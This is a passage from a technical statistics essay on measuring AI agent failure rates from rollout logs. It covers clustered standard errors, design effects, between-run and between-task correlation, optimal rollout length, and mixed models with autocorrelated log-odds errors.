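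B⁻¹ M B⁻¹, where B = sum of Dᵀ V⁻¹ D and M = sum of Dᵀ V⁻¹ (y − μ)(y − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ D

Statisticians call this expression a sandwich because M sits between two copies of B⁻¹. B comes from the guess, and M comes from the observed deviations. If the guess is right, M is close to B and the expression is close to B⁻¹. If the guess is wrong, the error bars are still valid with enough rollouts, although a better guess could have made the estimates more precise. Miller derives the clustered standard error from a sandwich of this kind, for a regression with only a constant.

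With only a constant and one working correlation, a, for every pair, the equations have a simple solution:

estimated rate = (sum of wF) / (sum of wm), where w = 1 / (1 + (m − 1)a)

If all rollouts have the same length, w cancels, so the guess doesn't affect the estimated rate. Setting a = 0 gives the pooled rate, and setting a = 1 gives the unweighted average of the rollouts' failure rates.

Independence is often the safest working correlation for agent logs, even though it is plainly false. If failures lead to debugging steps, as in the earlier example, and the regression includes the type of step, any other working correlation can bias the coefficients, however many rollouts there are. With working independence, the regression estimates the average failure rate for each type of step, and the robust variance accounts for the dependence.

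### Rollouts of unequal length

In real logs, rollouts differ in length, so the pooled rate divides the number of failed steps by a total number of steps that also varies by chance. Suppose that 50 rollouts take 20 steps each and fail on 2% of them, while another 50 take 80 steps each and fail on 6%. The pooled rate is 5.2%, because four-fifths of the steps come from the long rollouts. The average of the per-rollout rates is 4%. Generalized estimating equations with a working correlation of 0.1 would give 4.3%.

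Each of these estimates is defensible. The pooled rate is the chance that a randomly chosen step is a failure, and the average of the per-rollout rates is the expected share of failed steps in a randomly chosen rollout. The 4.3% is harder to defend as a headline figure because its meaning depends on the analyst's guess about the correlation. The clustered standard error works for the pooled rate without adjustment, since F − ms is the difference between a rollout's failure count and the count expected for its length.

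A harder problem arises when failure changes the length of a rollout. An agent may crash after an error, or evaluators may stop it for safety. The table shows how the pooled rate in a very large evaluation changes if every rollout stops at its first failure instead of running for 50 steps.

| Source of failures | Pooled rate, 50 steps each | Pooled rate, stopping at first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps at 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
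| Half the rollouts at 2%, half at 6% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Two-state chain, r = 0.6 | 4.0% | 1.7% |

If the steps are independent, stopping early removes failures and successes in the same proportion. If some rollouts are more prone to failure than others, those rollouts end sooner and contribute fewer steps. In the two-state chain, stopping removes the later failures in each burst, so the pooled rate mostly reflects how often bursts begin. Averaging the rollouts' own failure rates doesn't solve the problem. With independent steps that each fail 4% of the time, that average would be about 13%, because a rollout that fails at its first step and stops has a failure rate of 100%.

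The bias can also go the other way. If the rollouts with a 6% failure rate run for 100 steps while those at 2% finish in 50, the pooled rate rises to 4.7%. A clustered standard error doesn't correct this bias, since it only measures how much the estimate would vary around the biased value. Evaluators can at least record why each rollout ended and, where it is safe, let the agent continue after a failure. They can then report the failure rate under a stated stopping rule, such as "up to 50 steps, with no early stopping".

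### Rollouts that share a task

Separately started rollouts of the same task still share its difficulty. Suppose the 100 rollouts in the running example are ten runs of each of ten tasks. Suppose also that two steps of the same rollout have a correlation of 0.2, as before, and two steps from different rollouts of the same task have a correlation of 0.1. The 95% interval for the failure rate on new tasks then has a half-width of about 4.1 percentage points, but an evaluator who clustered by rollout would report about 1.7.

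Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out the variance for evaluations that score each run as a whole. With M tasks and N runs of each,

variance of the mean = ( τ² + E[p(1 − p)] / N ) / M

where p is the agent's true chance of success on a task, τ² is the variance of p across tasks, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance of a single run once the task is given. Additional runs shrink only the part that involves N. Additional tasks shrink everything.

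In one numerical example, 20 tasks have success probabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and each task is run 20 times. The mean success rate is 48.25% under either method of calculation, but the standard error is 7.3 percentage points if the runs are grouped by task and 2.5 if all 400 are treated as independent. Adding more runs per task keeps shrinking the second figure towards zero, even though the evaluation still has only 20 tasks.

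Milletarì and Kundu drop the τ² term when evaluators care only about the tasks in the benchmark, and pooling then makes the error bar too wide. For example, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. It failed 83 tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight. For one session of 512 runs, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.75 points, while counting only the variation within tasks gives 1.01. From these two figures we can estimate an ICC of about 0.66, which implies a standard error of about 3.0 points for new tasks of the same kind. The binomial figure is therefore too large for the benchmark's own tasks and too small for new ones.

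Repeated runs of an AI system on the same task often all have the same outcome. METR, a research nonprofit, runs AI agents repeatedly on software tasks and relates their success to how long each task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For 83% of system-task pairs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, whereas a statistical model with independent runs predicted about 60%.

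That prediction assumes that success depends only on the system and the task's human time. The gap therefore doesn't show that one run affects another. If half of all one-hour tasks were trivial for an agent and half were impossible, every set of runs would be unanimous even with perfectly independent runs. What the gap does show is that a sixth run of a task adds little to what five runs have already revealed about one-hour tasks in general. Nguyen and Fithian add a correlation between runs to their own model, which gives less weight to pairs with many runs. (The same agreement between runs can help to identify whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task, as Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows under further assumptions.)

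In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the ICC directly, mostly with 64 runs per question. On GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, it ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. But their formula for the standard error divides by the total number of runs, as if they were independent. For GPT-5 with web search on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, where accuracy was 44.2% and the ICC was 0.629, that formula gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Applying the design effect raises it to about 7.8 points for estimating accuracy on new questions of the same kind.

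Repeating the grading instead of the run is even less informative. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and that the naive standard error was about 2.7 times too small in the median case. For the most consistent judge under the benchmark's own prompt, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123. The dependence also biased some estimates. The paper used a statistical model that infers a judge's error rate from how often its ratings agree. When such a model assumes independent ratings, a judge that repeats the same mistake appears reliable, and this version underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings.

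Tasks can also share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examined GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school maths template, and SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 software tasks come from 12 code repositories. The table converts each ICC into the number of independent outcomes that would give the same precision as ten related ones.

| Study | Related outcomes | ICC | Worth of ten |
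|---|---|---|---|
| Mustahsan and colleagues | Runs of one GAIA question | 0.30–0.77 | 1.3–2.7 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | Runs of one FRAMES question (document retrieval) | 0.50–0.71 | 1.4–1.8 |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | Runs of one coding task | about 0.66 | 1.4 |
| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | Judgments of one answer | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–1.8 |
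| Qiu | Variants of one maths template, averaged over 16 attempts each | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Qiu | Tasks from one code repository | 0.04 | 7.5 |

None of these ICCs applies to the steps within a rollout. They also depend on the mix of tasks, since a benchmark with many trivial and many impossible tasks will have a high ICC for almost any agent.

### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error averages squared deviations over many rollouts, because the squared deviation from a single rollout is a very poor estimate of how much rollouts vary. With few clusters, the standard error is noisy. It also tends to be too small, because the pooled rate is calculated from the same rollouts and so lies closer to their results than the true rate does. With G clusters of equal size, multiplying the squared standard error by G/(G − 1) removes this bias. For a 95% confidence interval, analysts also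 replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution, such as 2.26 for ten clusters or 2.78 for five.

Anglin tested corrections for clustering with about 30 texts per author and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.11. Intervals that ignored clustering by author contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Cluster bootstrap intervals contained it less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 authors. With 20 authors, intervals based on the effective sample size contained it 93.0% of the time, or 94.7% with the t correction added.

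More elaborate corrections include CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap. CR2 enlarges each cluster's deviations to allow for that cluster's own influence on the estimate. The wild cluster bootstrap simulates new data by randomly flipping the signs of all the deviations in a cluster together. Qiu notes that both still rely on the clusters in the sample. They can't provide information about kinds of task that the evaluation left out.

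In Qiu's experiments, the score on a set of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across repeated draws when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. With ten templates, intervals that assumed independent problems contained the true score 51% of the time, and a cluster bootstrap raised this only to 85%. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was 53% for 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories and 0% for 40 tasks from a single repository. Resampling one repository always returns the same repository, so the interval has zero width.

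Qiu's remedy is to take the ICC from other data and widen the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage in the concentrated designs to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench, the public results of three earlier systems were almost as good for planning as those of ten. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot needed at least 15 source questions to be reliable.

Developers who evaluate successive versions of an agent could do the same with their old logs, but the new version may fail differently. Even among SWE-bench systems, the ICC for repositories mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, which gives a design effect of 1.1 to 2.4 with 20 tasks per repository. I would still prefer a borrowed ICC to one estimated from four rollouts.

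The number of clusters can also be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose an evaluation has 100 rollouts and all the failures occur in four of them. By the usual standards, 100 clusters is plenty, but nearly all the information about clustering comes from those four.

### What the totals leave out

Rollout totals don't show how failures at different steps depend on each other. In the earlier example with 200 rollouts of 25 steps, a shared failure rate and a two-state chain both gave a design effect of about 3, and the clustered standard error would be correct for either. If the evaluators then extended the rollouts to 100 steps, the design effect would rise to about 9.3 under the shared rate but only to about 3.1 under the chain.

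A developer also can't tell from failure totals alone what to fix, because two agents with identical totals in every rollout could need quite different repairs. Better error recovery could remove most of the failures if one mistake leads to ten more, but it might do little if some tasks are simply too hard. Defenders of the method can fairly reply that an error bar isn't meant to diagnose anything, and that any model detailed enough to do so may get the error bar wrong. This limitation of the method matters more when evaluators use the failure rate to predict behaviour in longer rollouts or after a change to the agent.

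### More steps, more rollouts or more tasks

Outcomes in the same cluster tend to be similar, so a fixed number of outcomes usually gives a more precise estimate when evaluators spread them over more clusters. Mustahsan and colleagues show this with 400 runs when variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. Anglin finds the same pattern for 400 texts with an ICC of 0.1 and an accuracy of 90%. The confidence interval's half-width is 4.3 percentage points with ten texts per author and 9.3 with 50, partly because the second design has only eight authors and needs a larger t multiplier.

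Repeated runs are still useful when new tasks are unavailable. Miller gives an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third and four answers cut it by half, but the cut can never exceed two-thirds. Repetition is more valuable when evaluators care only about a fixed set of tasks, or when they compare two agents on the same tasks, because much of the shared difficulty then cancels. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models.

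For the length of a rollout, the best choice depends on costs. Suppose it costs C to start a rollout and c to run and grade each step. A budget of B then pays for B/(C + cm) rollouts of m steps. If all steps in a rollout have the same correlation, the variance of the failure rate is

x(1 − x)/B × (C + cm) × ( ICC + (1 − ICC)/m )

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on length. One, c × ICC × m, grows because longer rollouts repeat themselves. The other, C(1 − ICC)/m, shrinks because longer rollouts spread the start-up cost over more steps. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

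best m = √( (C/c) × (1 − ICC)/ICC )

If starting a rollout costs as much as 20 steps and the ICC is 0.1, the best rollout length is √(20 × 9), or about 13 steps. The 100 rollouts of 50 steps in the running example would cost as much as 7,000 steps and give a half-width of 1.32 percentage points. For the same money, evaluators could run 212 rollouts of 13 steps and reduce the half-width to 1.09 points. Any length from 8 to 20 steps gives a half-width within about 4% of the best. With an ICC of 0.01, the best length would be about 44 steps.

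Evaluators who stop an agent at step 13 of a 50-step task will never see the later failures, which may be the most common or the most serious. The formula is more useful when grading is the main expense. Evaluators can then run every rollout to its end, count the whole run as the start-up cost, and grade a random sample of its steps. If a complete run costs as much as grading 20 steps, they should grade about 13 steps from each. If the correlation fades with distance, 13 steps spread across the rollout will be less correlated than 13 in a row.

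The same formula gives the best number of runs per task if C is the cost of creating a task and c is the cost of a run. For the coding agent, with an ICC of about 0.66, the best number would be about three runs per task if a new task cost as much as 20 runs. If the tasks already exist and cost nothing to add, evaluators should run every task once before repeating any, although they need at least two runs of some tasks to estimate the ICC.

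## The case for a mixed model with autocorrelated errors

Rollout totals give a sound error bar, but they don't show whether a rollout was bad throughout or went wrong for ten steps and then recovered. A mixed model with autocorrelated errors estimates both kinds of variation from the order of the failures. It can also show how failure varies with the type of action, the task and the position in the rollout. However, evaluators have to assume a particular form for quantities that nobody observes.

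### Three stages of the model

The first stage is logistic regression. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so the regression works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which can take any value. For a log that records whether each step writes to a file,

log-odds of failure = β₀ + β₁ × write

where "write" is 1 for a step that writes and 0 for any other step. A failure chance of 4% corresponds to log-odds of −3.18. If β₁ is 0.7, writing doubles the odds, which raises a 4% chance to 7.7%. At this stage the steps are independent once the recorded features are known.

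The second stage adds a random intercept, an unobserved quantity b that shifts the log-odds of every step in a rollout by the same amount:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × write + b, with b ~ Normal(0, σ_b²)

The result is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a regression with unobserved random effects for outcomes such as pass or fail. As in the earlier model, rollouts have their own failure rates, but the log-odds of those rates follow a normal distribution instead of the rates following a beta distribution. If β₀ is −4 and σ_b is 2, 95% of rollouts have failure rates between 0.04% and 48% on steps that don't write.

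An ordinary GLMM still treats the steps of a rollout as independent once b is known, which, as *On Fitting Generalized Linear Mixed Effects Models for Longitudinal Binary Data* points out, may be untrue. The third stage therefore adds a latent autoregressive error, u, which drifts from step to step:

log-odds at step t = β₀ + β₁ × write + b + u_t

u_t = φ × u_(t−1) + e_t, with e_t ~ Normal(0, σ_e²)

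Here e_t is a new disturbance at each step, and φ, a number between −1 and 1, sets how slowly old disturbances fade. With φ = 0.8, a disturbance of 2 shrinks to 1.6 at the next step and to 0.66 after five steps. Such a disturbance might occur when an agent enters a confusing part of a codebase and leaves it a few steps later. In the long run u has variance σ_u² = σ_e²/(1 − φ²), so φ = 0.8 and σ_e = 1.2 give a standard deviation of 2.

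The two random terms together determine how closely the log-odds of two steps k apart resemble each other:

latent correlation = (σ_b² + σ_u² × φᵏ) / (σ_b² + σ_u²)

The correlation between two observations in the same rollout falls as they get further apart, but never below the share of variance that comes from differences between rollouts. The model therefore combines the constant correlation of the shared-rate model with the decaying correlation of the two-state chain.

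### Why the errors belong on the log-odds scale

In a linear regression for a measurement such as response time, each observation is a prediction plus an error with its own variance, and analysts can let those errors be autocorrelated directly. They can't do this with pass-or-fail outcomes, because the mean determines the variance. A step with failure probability p has variance p(1 − p). Molenberghs, Verbeke and colleagues (2010), in *A Family of Generalized Linear Models for Repeated Measures*, note that independent 0-or-1 outcomes cannot violate this relationship. Extra variation can appear only in groups of related outcomes.

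Adding an autocorrelated normal error to the outcome would also produce impossible values, such as 0.3 of a failure or a probability below zero. Adding the same error to the log-odds always gives a valid probability, and a separate random draw then determines whether the step fails.

That final draw makes the autocorrelation in the outcomes weaker than φ. Suppose β₀ is −4, σ_u is 2, φ is 0.8, and there is no b. The log-odds of neighbouring steps then have a correlation of 0.8, but their outcomes have a correlation of only about 0.18. Even if two steps always had the same log-odds, their outcomes would have a correlation of only 0.25, because differences in p account for a quarter of the variance of an outcome and the rest comes from the draw.

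The table shows three ways to split a latent variance of 4. The overall failure rate is 6.8% in every row, and the last two columns are for 100 rollouts of 50 steps each.

| Source of the latent variance | Correlation of neighbouring outcomes | Correlation at 20 steps | Design effect | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from drift, φ = 0.8 | 0.18 | below 0.01 | 2.4 | 1.07 points |
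| Half drift, half whole rollout | 0.21 | 0.10 | 6.7 | 1.80 points |
| All from the whole rollout | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13.4 | 2.54 points |

The correlation between neighbouring steps barely changes from row to row, so most of the information about the split is in pairs of steps that are far apart. In the first row, the correlation also fades more slowly than it would in a two-state chain. It is still 0.13 between steps that are two apart, whereas in a chain where it started at 0.18 it would have dropped to 0.03.

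Statistical software often reports an intraclass correlation on the latent scale, which is the wrong one for calculating the design effect. Its denominator usually includes π²/3, or 3.29, the variance of a standard logistic distribution. In the last row it would be 4/(4 + 3.29) = 0.55, giving a design effect of about 28 instead of 13.4.

### A typical rate and an average rate

Setting the random terms to zero gives the failure rate at typical log-odds. With β₀ = −4, this is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. Evaluators usually report the average rate over all rollouts and steps, which is 6.8% if the random terms have a combined standard deviation of 2.

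The gap arises because log-odds and probabilities don't rise in proportion. Moving the log-odds down by 2 from −4 lowers the failure chance from 1.8% to 0.2%, but moving them up by 2 raises it to 11.9%. The upward movements dominate the average. In symbols, with σ² as the total latent variance and z as a standard normal variable,

average rate = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + σz)))

This integral has no simple closed form, but a computer can evaluate it quickly. Dividing β₀ by √(1 + 0.346σ²) and converting the result to a probability gives an approximate value, which is 7.0% here.

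Confusing the typical rate with the average rate can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a second agent has an intercept of −3.5 and a latent standard deviation of 1. Its typical rate is 2.9%, higher than the first agent's 1.8%, but its average rate is lower, at 4.5%. An evaluator who compared intercepts would choose the first agent, which fails more often overall. The typical rate can still be useful for describing an ordinary stretch of work.

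To report the average with its uncertainty, evaluators can work from many plausible sets of parameter values:

1. Draw β₀, the other coefficients and the latent variances together, either from a Bayesian fit or from the approximate joint distribution of the maximum-likelihood estimates.
2. For each kind of step in the intended mix, average the failure chance over the random effects, using the total latent variance.
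3. Weight those averages by how common each kind of step is, which gives one overall rate.
4. Repeat for several thousand draws and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The parameters must come from the same draw because their estimation errors are correlated. With the intercept held at −4, changing the latent standard deviation from 1.5 to 2.5 raises the average failure rate from 4.4% to 9.6%. In a real fit, a larger standard deviation tends to come with a lower intercept, since the data determine the average much more precisely than they determine either parameter. Drawing the parameters separately would make the interval far too wide. Evaluators who care only about the tasks they ran should keep each task's fitted effect and average over the other random terms.

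The autocorrelation φ affects how much information the log provides about the average, and therefore the width of the interval. Once σ_u is known, the average itself doesn't depend on φ.

### Computing the likelihood

To fit the model, software looks for parameter values that make the observed record probable. If b and the whole path of u were known, the probability of a rollout's record would be a simple product, with a factor p_t for each failure and 1 − p_t for each success. Since they are unknown, the likelihood averages that product over every value of b and every possible path:

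L = ∫ … ∫ [ product over t of p_t^(y_t) × (1 − p_t)^(1 − y_t) ] × g(b) × g(u₁, …, u_m) db du₁ … du_m

Here y_t is 1 if step t fails and 0 if it doesn't, and g stands for the normal densities. With 50 steps, the integral has 51 dimensions. If rollouts share a task effect, the integral covers all the rollouts of that task at once. With a random intercept alone, it has only one dimension per rollout, so that model is much easier to fit.

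Penalized quasi-likelihood (PQL) avoids the integral. It replaces each outcome with a value on the log-odds scale, fits a linear mixed model to those values, updates the predictions and repeats. The replacement is a straight-line approximation, which is crude for rare failures. At a predicted failure chance of 2%, a success becomes log-odds of −4.9 and a failure becomes +46. The linear model treats both values as draws from a normal distribution centered around −3.9.

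PQL makes autocorrelation easy to include. Alvergne, Vlajic Wheeler and Högqvist Tabor (2018), in *Do sexually transmitted infections exacerbate negative premenstrual symptoms?*, used it on daily yes-or-no symptom reports from 865 women, with an intercept for each woman and residuals autocorrelated from day to day. Their data are structured like an agent log, with women in place of rollouts and days in place of steps. But the fitted φ describes autocorrelation in PQL's approximated values, so it means something slightly different from the φ of a latent process that could have generated the zeros and ones.

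The Laplace approximation finds the most probable values of b and u given the data and the current parameters, fits a bell-shaped surface around that peak, and uses the surface's known volume in place of the integral. It is fast even with thousands of latent values. For greater accuracy, adaptive Gaussian quadrature evaluates the function at several points around the peak and takes a weighted sum. With seven points per dimension, a random intercept needs seven evaluations per rollout, but a full grid for a 51-dimensional integral would need about 10⁴³ evaluations.

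In simulations, *An assessment of estimation methods for generalized linear mixed models* (2013) found both methods very accurate when each random effect had a moderate to large number of observations. That is encouraging for an intercept that 50 steps share, but less so for u, because each u_t has only one outcome of its own and the approximation has to get the rest of its information from neighbouring steps.

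Dunsmuir, McKendry and Dean (2016), in *Modelling discrete valued cross sectional time series with observation driven models*, keep quadrature practical by calculating the serial term from past outcomes instead of treating it as unobserved. That leaves only the ordinary random effects to integrate out, and the team found that surprisingly few quadrature points were enough. In their example, 32 listeners gave yes-or-no responses to music at 303 time points. Regressing on earlier outcomes in this way addresses a different causal question, which a later section discusses.

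Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a long series of samples of the parameters and latent values together, so that each combination appears roughly in proportion to its probability given the data and prior assumptions. It doesn't need a bell-shaped approximation, and its samples can be used directly in the averaging procedure above. However, it is slow, because for the running example it would have to sample 5,000 values of u and 100 values of b along with the main parameters.

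According to *Generalized Linear Mixed Models for Binary Data*, adaptive quadrature had become the preferred method for binary outcomes, but researchers still often used penalized quasi-likelihood (PQL). PQL seems the hardest of the four methods to justify for agent steps, where failures are rare and each outcome is a single 0 or 1.

### Leaving out the autocorrelation

Because the full integral takes a lot of computation, analysts may hope to ignore the serial part and still get good estimates. Whether they can depends on what they want to estimate and which simpler model they use.

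Dunsmuir and He (2016), in *Marginal Estimation of Parameter Driven Binomial Time Series Models*, studied a single long series with a latent autocorrelated process. In their main example, the log-odds are a linear trend, which starts at 1 and rises by 2 over the series, plus a latent error with variance 1. As the series gets longer, the ordinary logistic regression estimates of the starting value and the rise converge to 0.82 and 1.76 rather than 1 and 2.

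This bias affects coefficients that are meant to describe a "typical rate", the success rate with the latent error held at a fixed value. The shrunken coefficients still approximately describe how the average success rate changes over the series, and a logistic regression with an intercept reproduces the overall observed rate exactly. Evaluators who want only a pooled failure rate can therefore ignore this bias, although they still need a better error bar. The bias matters if they use the fitted coefficients to predict a single rollout.

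Dunsmuir and He's alternative keeps the latent variance and drops the autocorrelation. It gives every observation its own independent random effect, which reduces the huge integral to a product of one-dimensional ones:

L₁ = product over t of ∫ p_t^(y_t) × (1 − p_t)^(1 − y_t) × g(u_t) du_t

They call this a marginal likelihood. They prove that, under regularity conditions, its estimates of the coefficients and the latent variance approach the true values as the series grows, even though the latent errors are autocorrelated. The formula misstates the dependence between steps but uses the correct distribution at each step. As with generalized estimating equations, the standard errors need a separate correction for dependence.

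This approach has a serious practical problem with binary data. The fit often estimates the latent variance as exactly zero, which reduces the model to the ordinary logistic regression it was supposed to improve on. In 10,000 simulated series of 200 binary outcomes, this happened 45.5% of the time. The rate was the same with 1,000 outcomes and 42.9% with 5,000. These simulations used independent latent errors, but strong autocorrelation made little difference in shorter series. Dunsmuir and He calculate that reducing the probability of a zero estimate to 1% would take about a million observations.

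A single 0 or 1 at each time point gives almost no information about latent variance. A model with an intercept of −4 and a latent standard deviation of 2 gives each step a 6.8% chance of failure, and so does a model with an intercept of −2.62 and no latent variance. Covariates can in principle distinguish the two models, because latent variance slightly changes the shape of the curve relating the covariates to the failure rate. In Dunsmuir and He's example, the difference in shape was barely detectable. Using two trials at each time point cut the rate of degenerate fits to about 7% with 200 time points and 1% with 500, because pairs of outcomes at the same latent value give direct evidence of whether that value varies.

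Another simulation seems at first to contradict the consistency result. *A comparison of statistical methods for the analysis of binary repeated measures* generated yes-or-no data resembling a veterinary dataset, with four or eight time points per animal and animals grouped in larger clusters. The latent correlation between successive time points was 1, 0.9 or 0.5. When it was 1, meaning each animal's latent value never changed, maximum likelihood and MCMC both performed well, but PQL biased the regression coefficients towards zero. At 0.9 and 0.5, the random-effects methods gave estimates that were too low. Methods that model the average rate, such as generalized estimating equations, were little affected.

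The two results are compatible because the simplified models differ. Dunsmuir and He's model allows a new latent value at every observation, while a model with a random intercept for each animal holds that animal's latent value constant. If the latent value drifts, the intercept captures only the lasting part, and the rest shrinks the coefficients toward zero, as it would in ordinary logistic regression. In the example where drift accounts for half the latent variance, a model with only a rollout intercept would estimate β₀ at roughly −3.1 instead of −4. It would also underestimate the latent variance, and the two errors would largely cancel in the average rate.

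Leaving out u does little harm to the estimate of a headline failure rate, and clustering by rollout can correct its error bar. Analysts have a much stronger reason to include u if they want to interpret coefficients for individual rollouts or predict how failures will be distributed within one.

### What the model adds

When evaluators only need to estimate a single average rate from rollouts of equal length, the mixed model offers little that a clustered standard error doesn't. It becomes useful when they want to learn more from the log.

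Covariates let analysts estimate how much riskier one type of action is than another, and predict the failure rate under a different mix of actions. If failures become more common towards the end of every rollout, adding the step number as a covariate should capture that trend. The latent error models changes in failure risk that differ from one rollout to the next. Theoretical Ecology's *Correlation structures* advises analysts to remove trends with regression terms or smooth curves before adding a correlation structure, because a trend left in the errors can look like strong autocorrelation.

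The model can also predict the design effect for longer rollouts. If the evaluators extended the three examples in the earlier table to 200 steps each, the design effect would rise from 2.4 to about 2.5 for pure drift, from 6.7 to 21 for the even split, and from 13.4 to 51 for lasting differences. This prediction assumes that longer rollouts would behave like the shorter ones, which an evaluator can't verify without running some.

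Partial pooling helps estimate failure rates for individual tasks. A mixed model pulls each task's estimate towards the average for all tasks, and does so more strongly when the task has less data. If task failure rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 4% and an ICC of 0.2, the prior is equivalent to four steps with 0.16 failures. A new task with three failures in a 10-step rollout would then have an estimated failure rate of 3.16/14, or 23%, instead of 30%. With no failures in ten steps, the estimate would be 1.1% instead of zero.

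Some disturbances, such as a slow server or a faulty search tool, affect many rollouts at the same time. *Regularisation of Generalised Linear Mixed Models with autoregressive random effect* (Chauvet, Trottier and Bry, 2019) combines an intercept for each individual with an autoregressive effect that all individuals share at each moment. An evaluation with accurate timestamps could use a similar shared effect. In the paper's simulations with ten individuals, longer series improved the estimate of the autocorrelation but not the estimate of how much individuals differ. The simulations used counts rather than binary outcomes, but this result should carry over to evaluations, where only more rollouts would improve the estimate of how much rollouts differ.

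### Mixed models in AI evaluations

The most developed example in AI evaluation is *HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose hierarchical Bayesian regressions, in which results for individual tasks or subjects inform estimates for the groups they belong to, and vice versa. They fit the models with MCMC and recommend them especially when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points.

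In their first example, the overall accuracy depends heavily on how the average is defined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, while the hierarchical model's overall estimate is about 66%, midway between the two subjects. Luettgau and colleagues regard the pooled figure as an overestimate, but it could still be correct as an estimate of how often Claude succeeds on a question drawn from this collection.

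In the same example, the prior for the spread between subjects puts 95% of its weight on standard deviations below 0.2 in log-odds, yet coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8. With thousands of answers, the data easily outweigh the prior, but with ten answers per subject, the prior would pull the two estimates strongly together. The choice of prior therefore matters most for small datasets, which are also where hierarchical models are most attractive.

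Luettgau and colleagues' agent example uses GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, with 165 tasks, four models and 11,650 attempts in total. Most tasks had success rates of either 0 or 1, so the team used a beta-binomial model, which draws each task's success rate from a beta distribution that can concentrate near 0 and 1. The model describes whole attempts and treats repeated attempts at a task as independent given that task's success rate. A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, reports that hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than cluster-bootstrap estimates. Partial pooling and priors are expected to make estimates more stable, so this result alone doesn't show that the hierarchical estimates were more accurate.

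Other evaluators use simpler versions of this model. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compared language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, with a random effect for each paper, and found no strong evidence that four cheaper or rival models differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) used a random effect for each species because some species appeared more than once. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on financial work, fitted a linear mixed model with a random effect for each question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used random effects for items, prompt wordings and several of their interactions, and counted the software around an agent as part of the prompt wording.

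None of the model formulas in these works includes an autocorrelated error term. This is reasonable for most of them, since they analyse separate answers or whole attempts, which have no natural order. But evaluators who want to model steps within rollouts have no established example from AI evaluation to copy, and would have to borrow from fields such as medicine and ecology. They could start from the HiBayES software, which accepts custom models and reads logs from Inspect, the Institute's evaluation framework.

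### Weak identification and wrong assumptions

An autocorrelated latent error is easier to detect than an independent one because it produces runs of failures in the log. When Hunter, in *Autocorrelation Residual Diagnostics for brms*, asked how to check for autocorrelation in 0-or-1 data, a respondent warned that latent normal residuals tend to be unidentifiable there. In a string of outcomes that are each 1 half the time, nobody can tell whether the latent variance is zero or huge. This warning applies fully when φ is zero. As φ moves away from zero, the correlations between outcomes give some information about σ_u, but it is weak because a small, persistent error can produce nearly the same correlation between neighbours as a large, short-lived one. Separating the two requires many pairs of steps at different distances.

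Short rollouts also make it hard to separate the intercept b from the autocorrelated error u. With φ = 0.98, the latent errors at the two ends of a 10-step rollout have a correlation of 0.83, so u behaves almost like an intercept, and software may split the variance between b and u almost arbitrarily. Over 50 steps the correlation falls to 0.37, and the two become easier to tell apart. A different split might hardly change the average rate and its error bar at the observed length, but it could greatly change forecasts for longer rollouts. Estimates of autocorrelation from short sequences are also biased, which a later section examines.

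The assumption of a normal distribution is also questionable. In the example with an average rate of 6.8%, more than half of all failures come from the roughly 10% of steps with the highest log-odds. If most rollouts in the log are sound but the agent is completely stuck in a few, a normal distribution may fit most of the data well but fit that upper tail poorly, and the average rate for new rollouts depends heavily on the tail.

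The model also uses the same φ and σ_u for every rollout. Dunsmuir and colleagues had to let the strength of serial dependence differ between series in every dataset they had analysed. Their series were much longer than most rollouts, and a rollout of 50 steps with two failures has too little data to estimate its own φ. A compromise is to let φ differ between broad groups, such as coding and web-browsing tasks.

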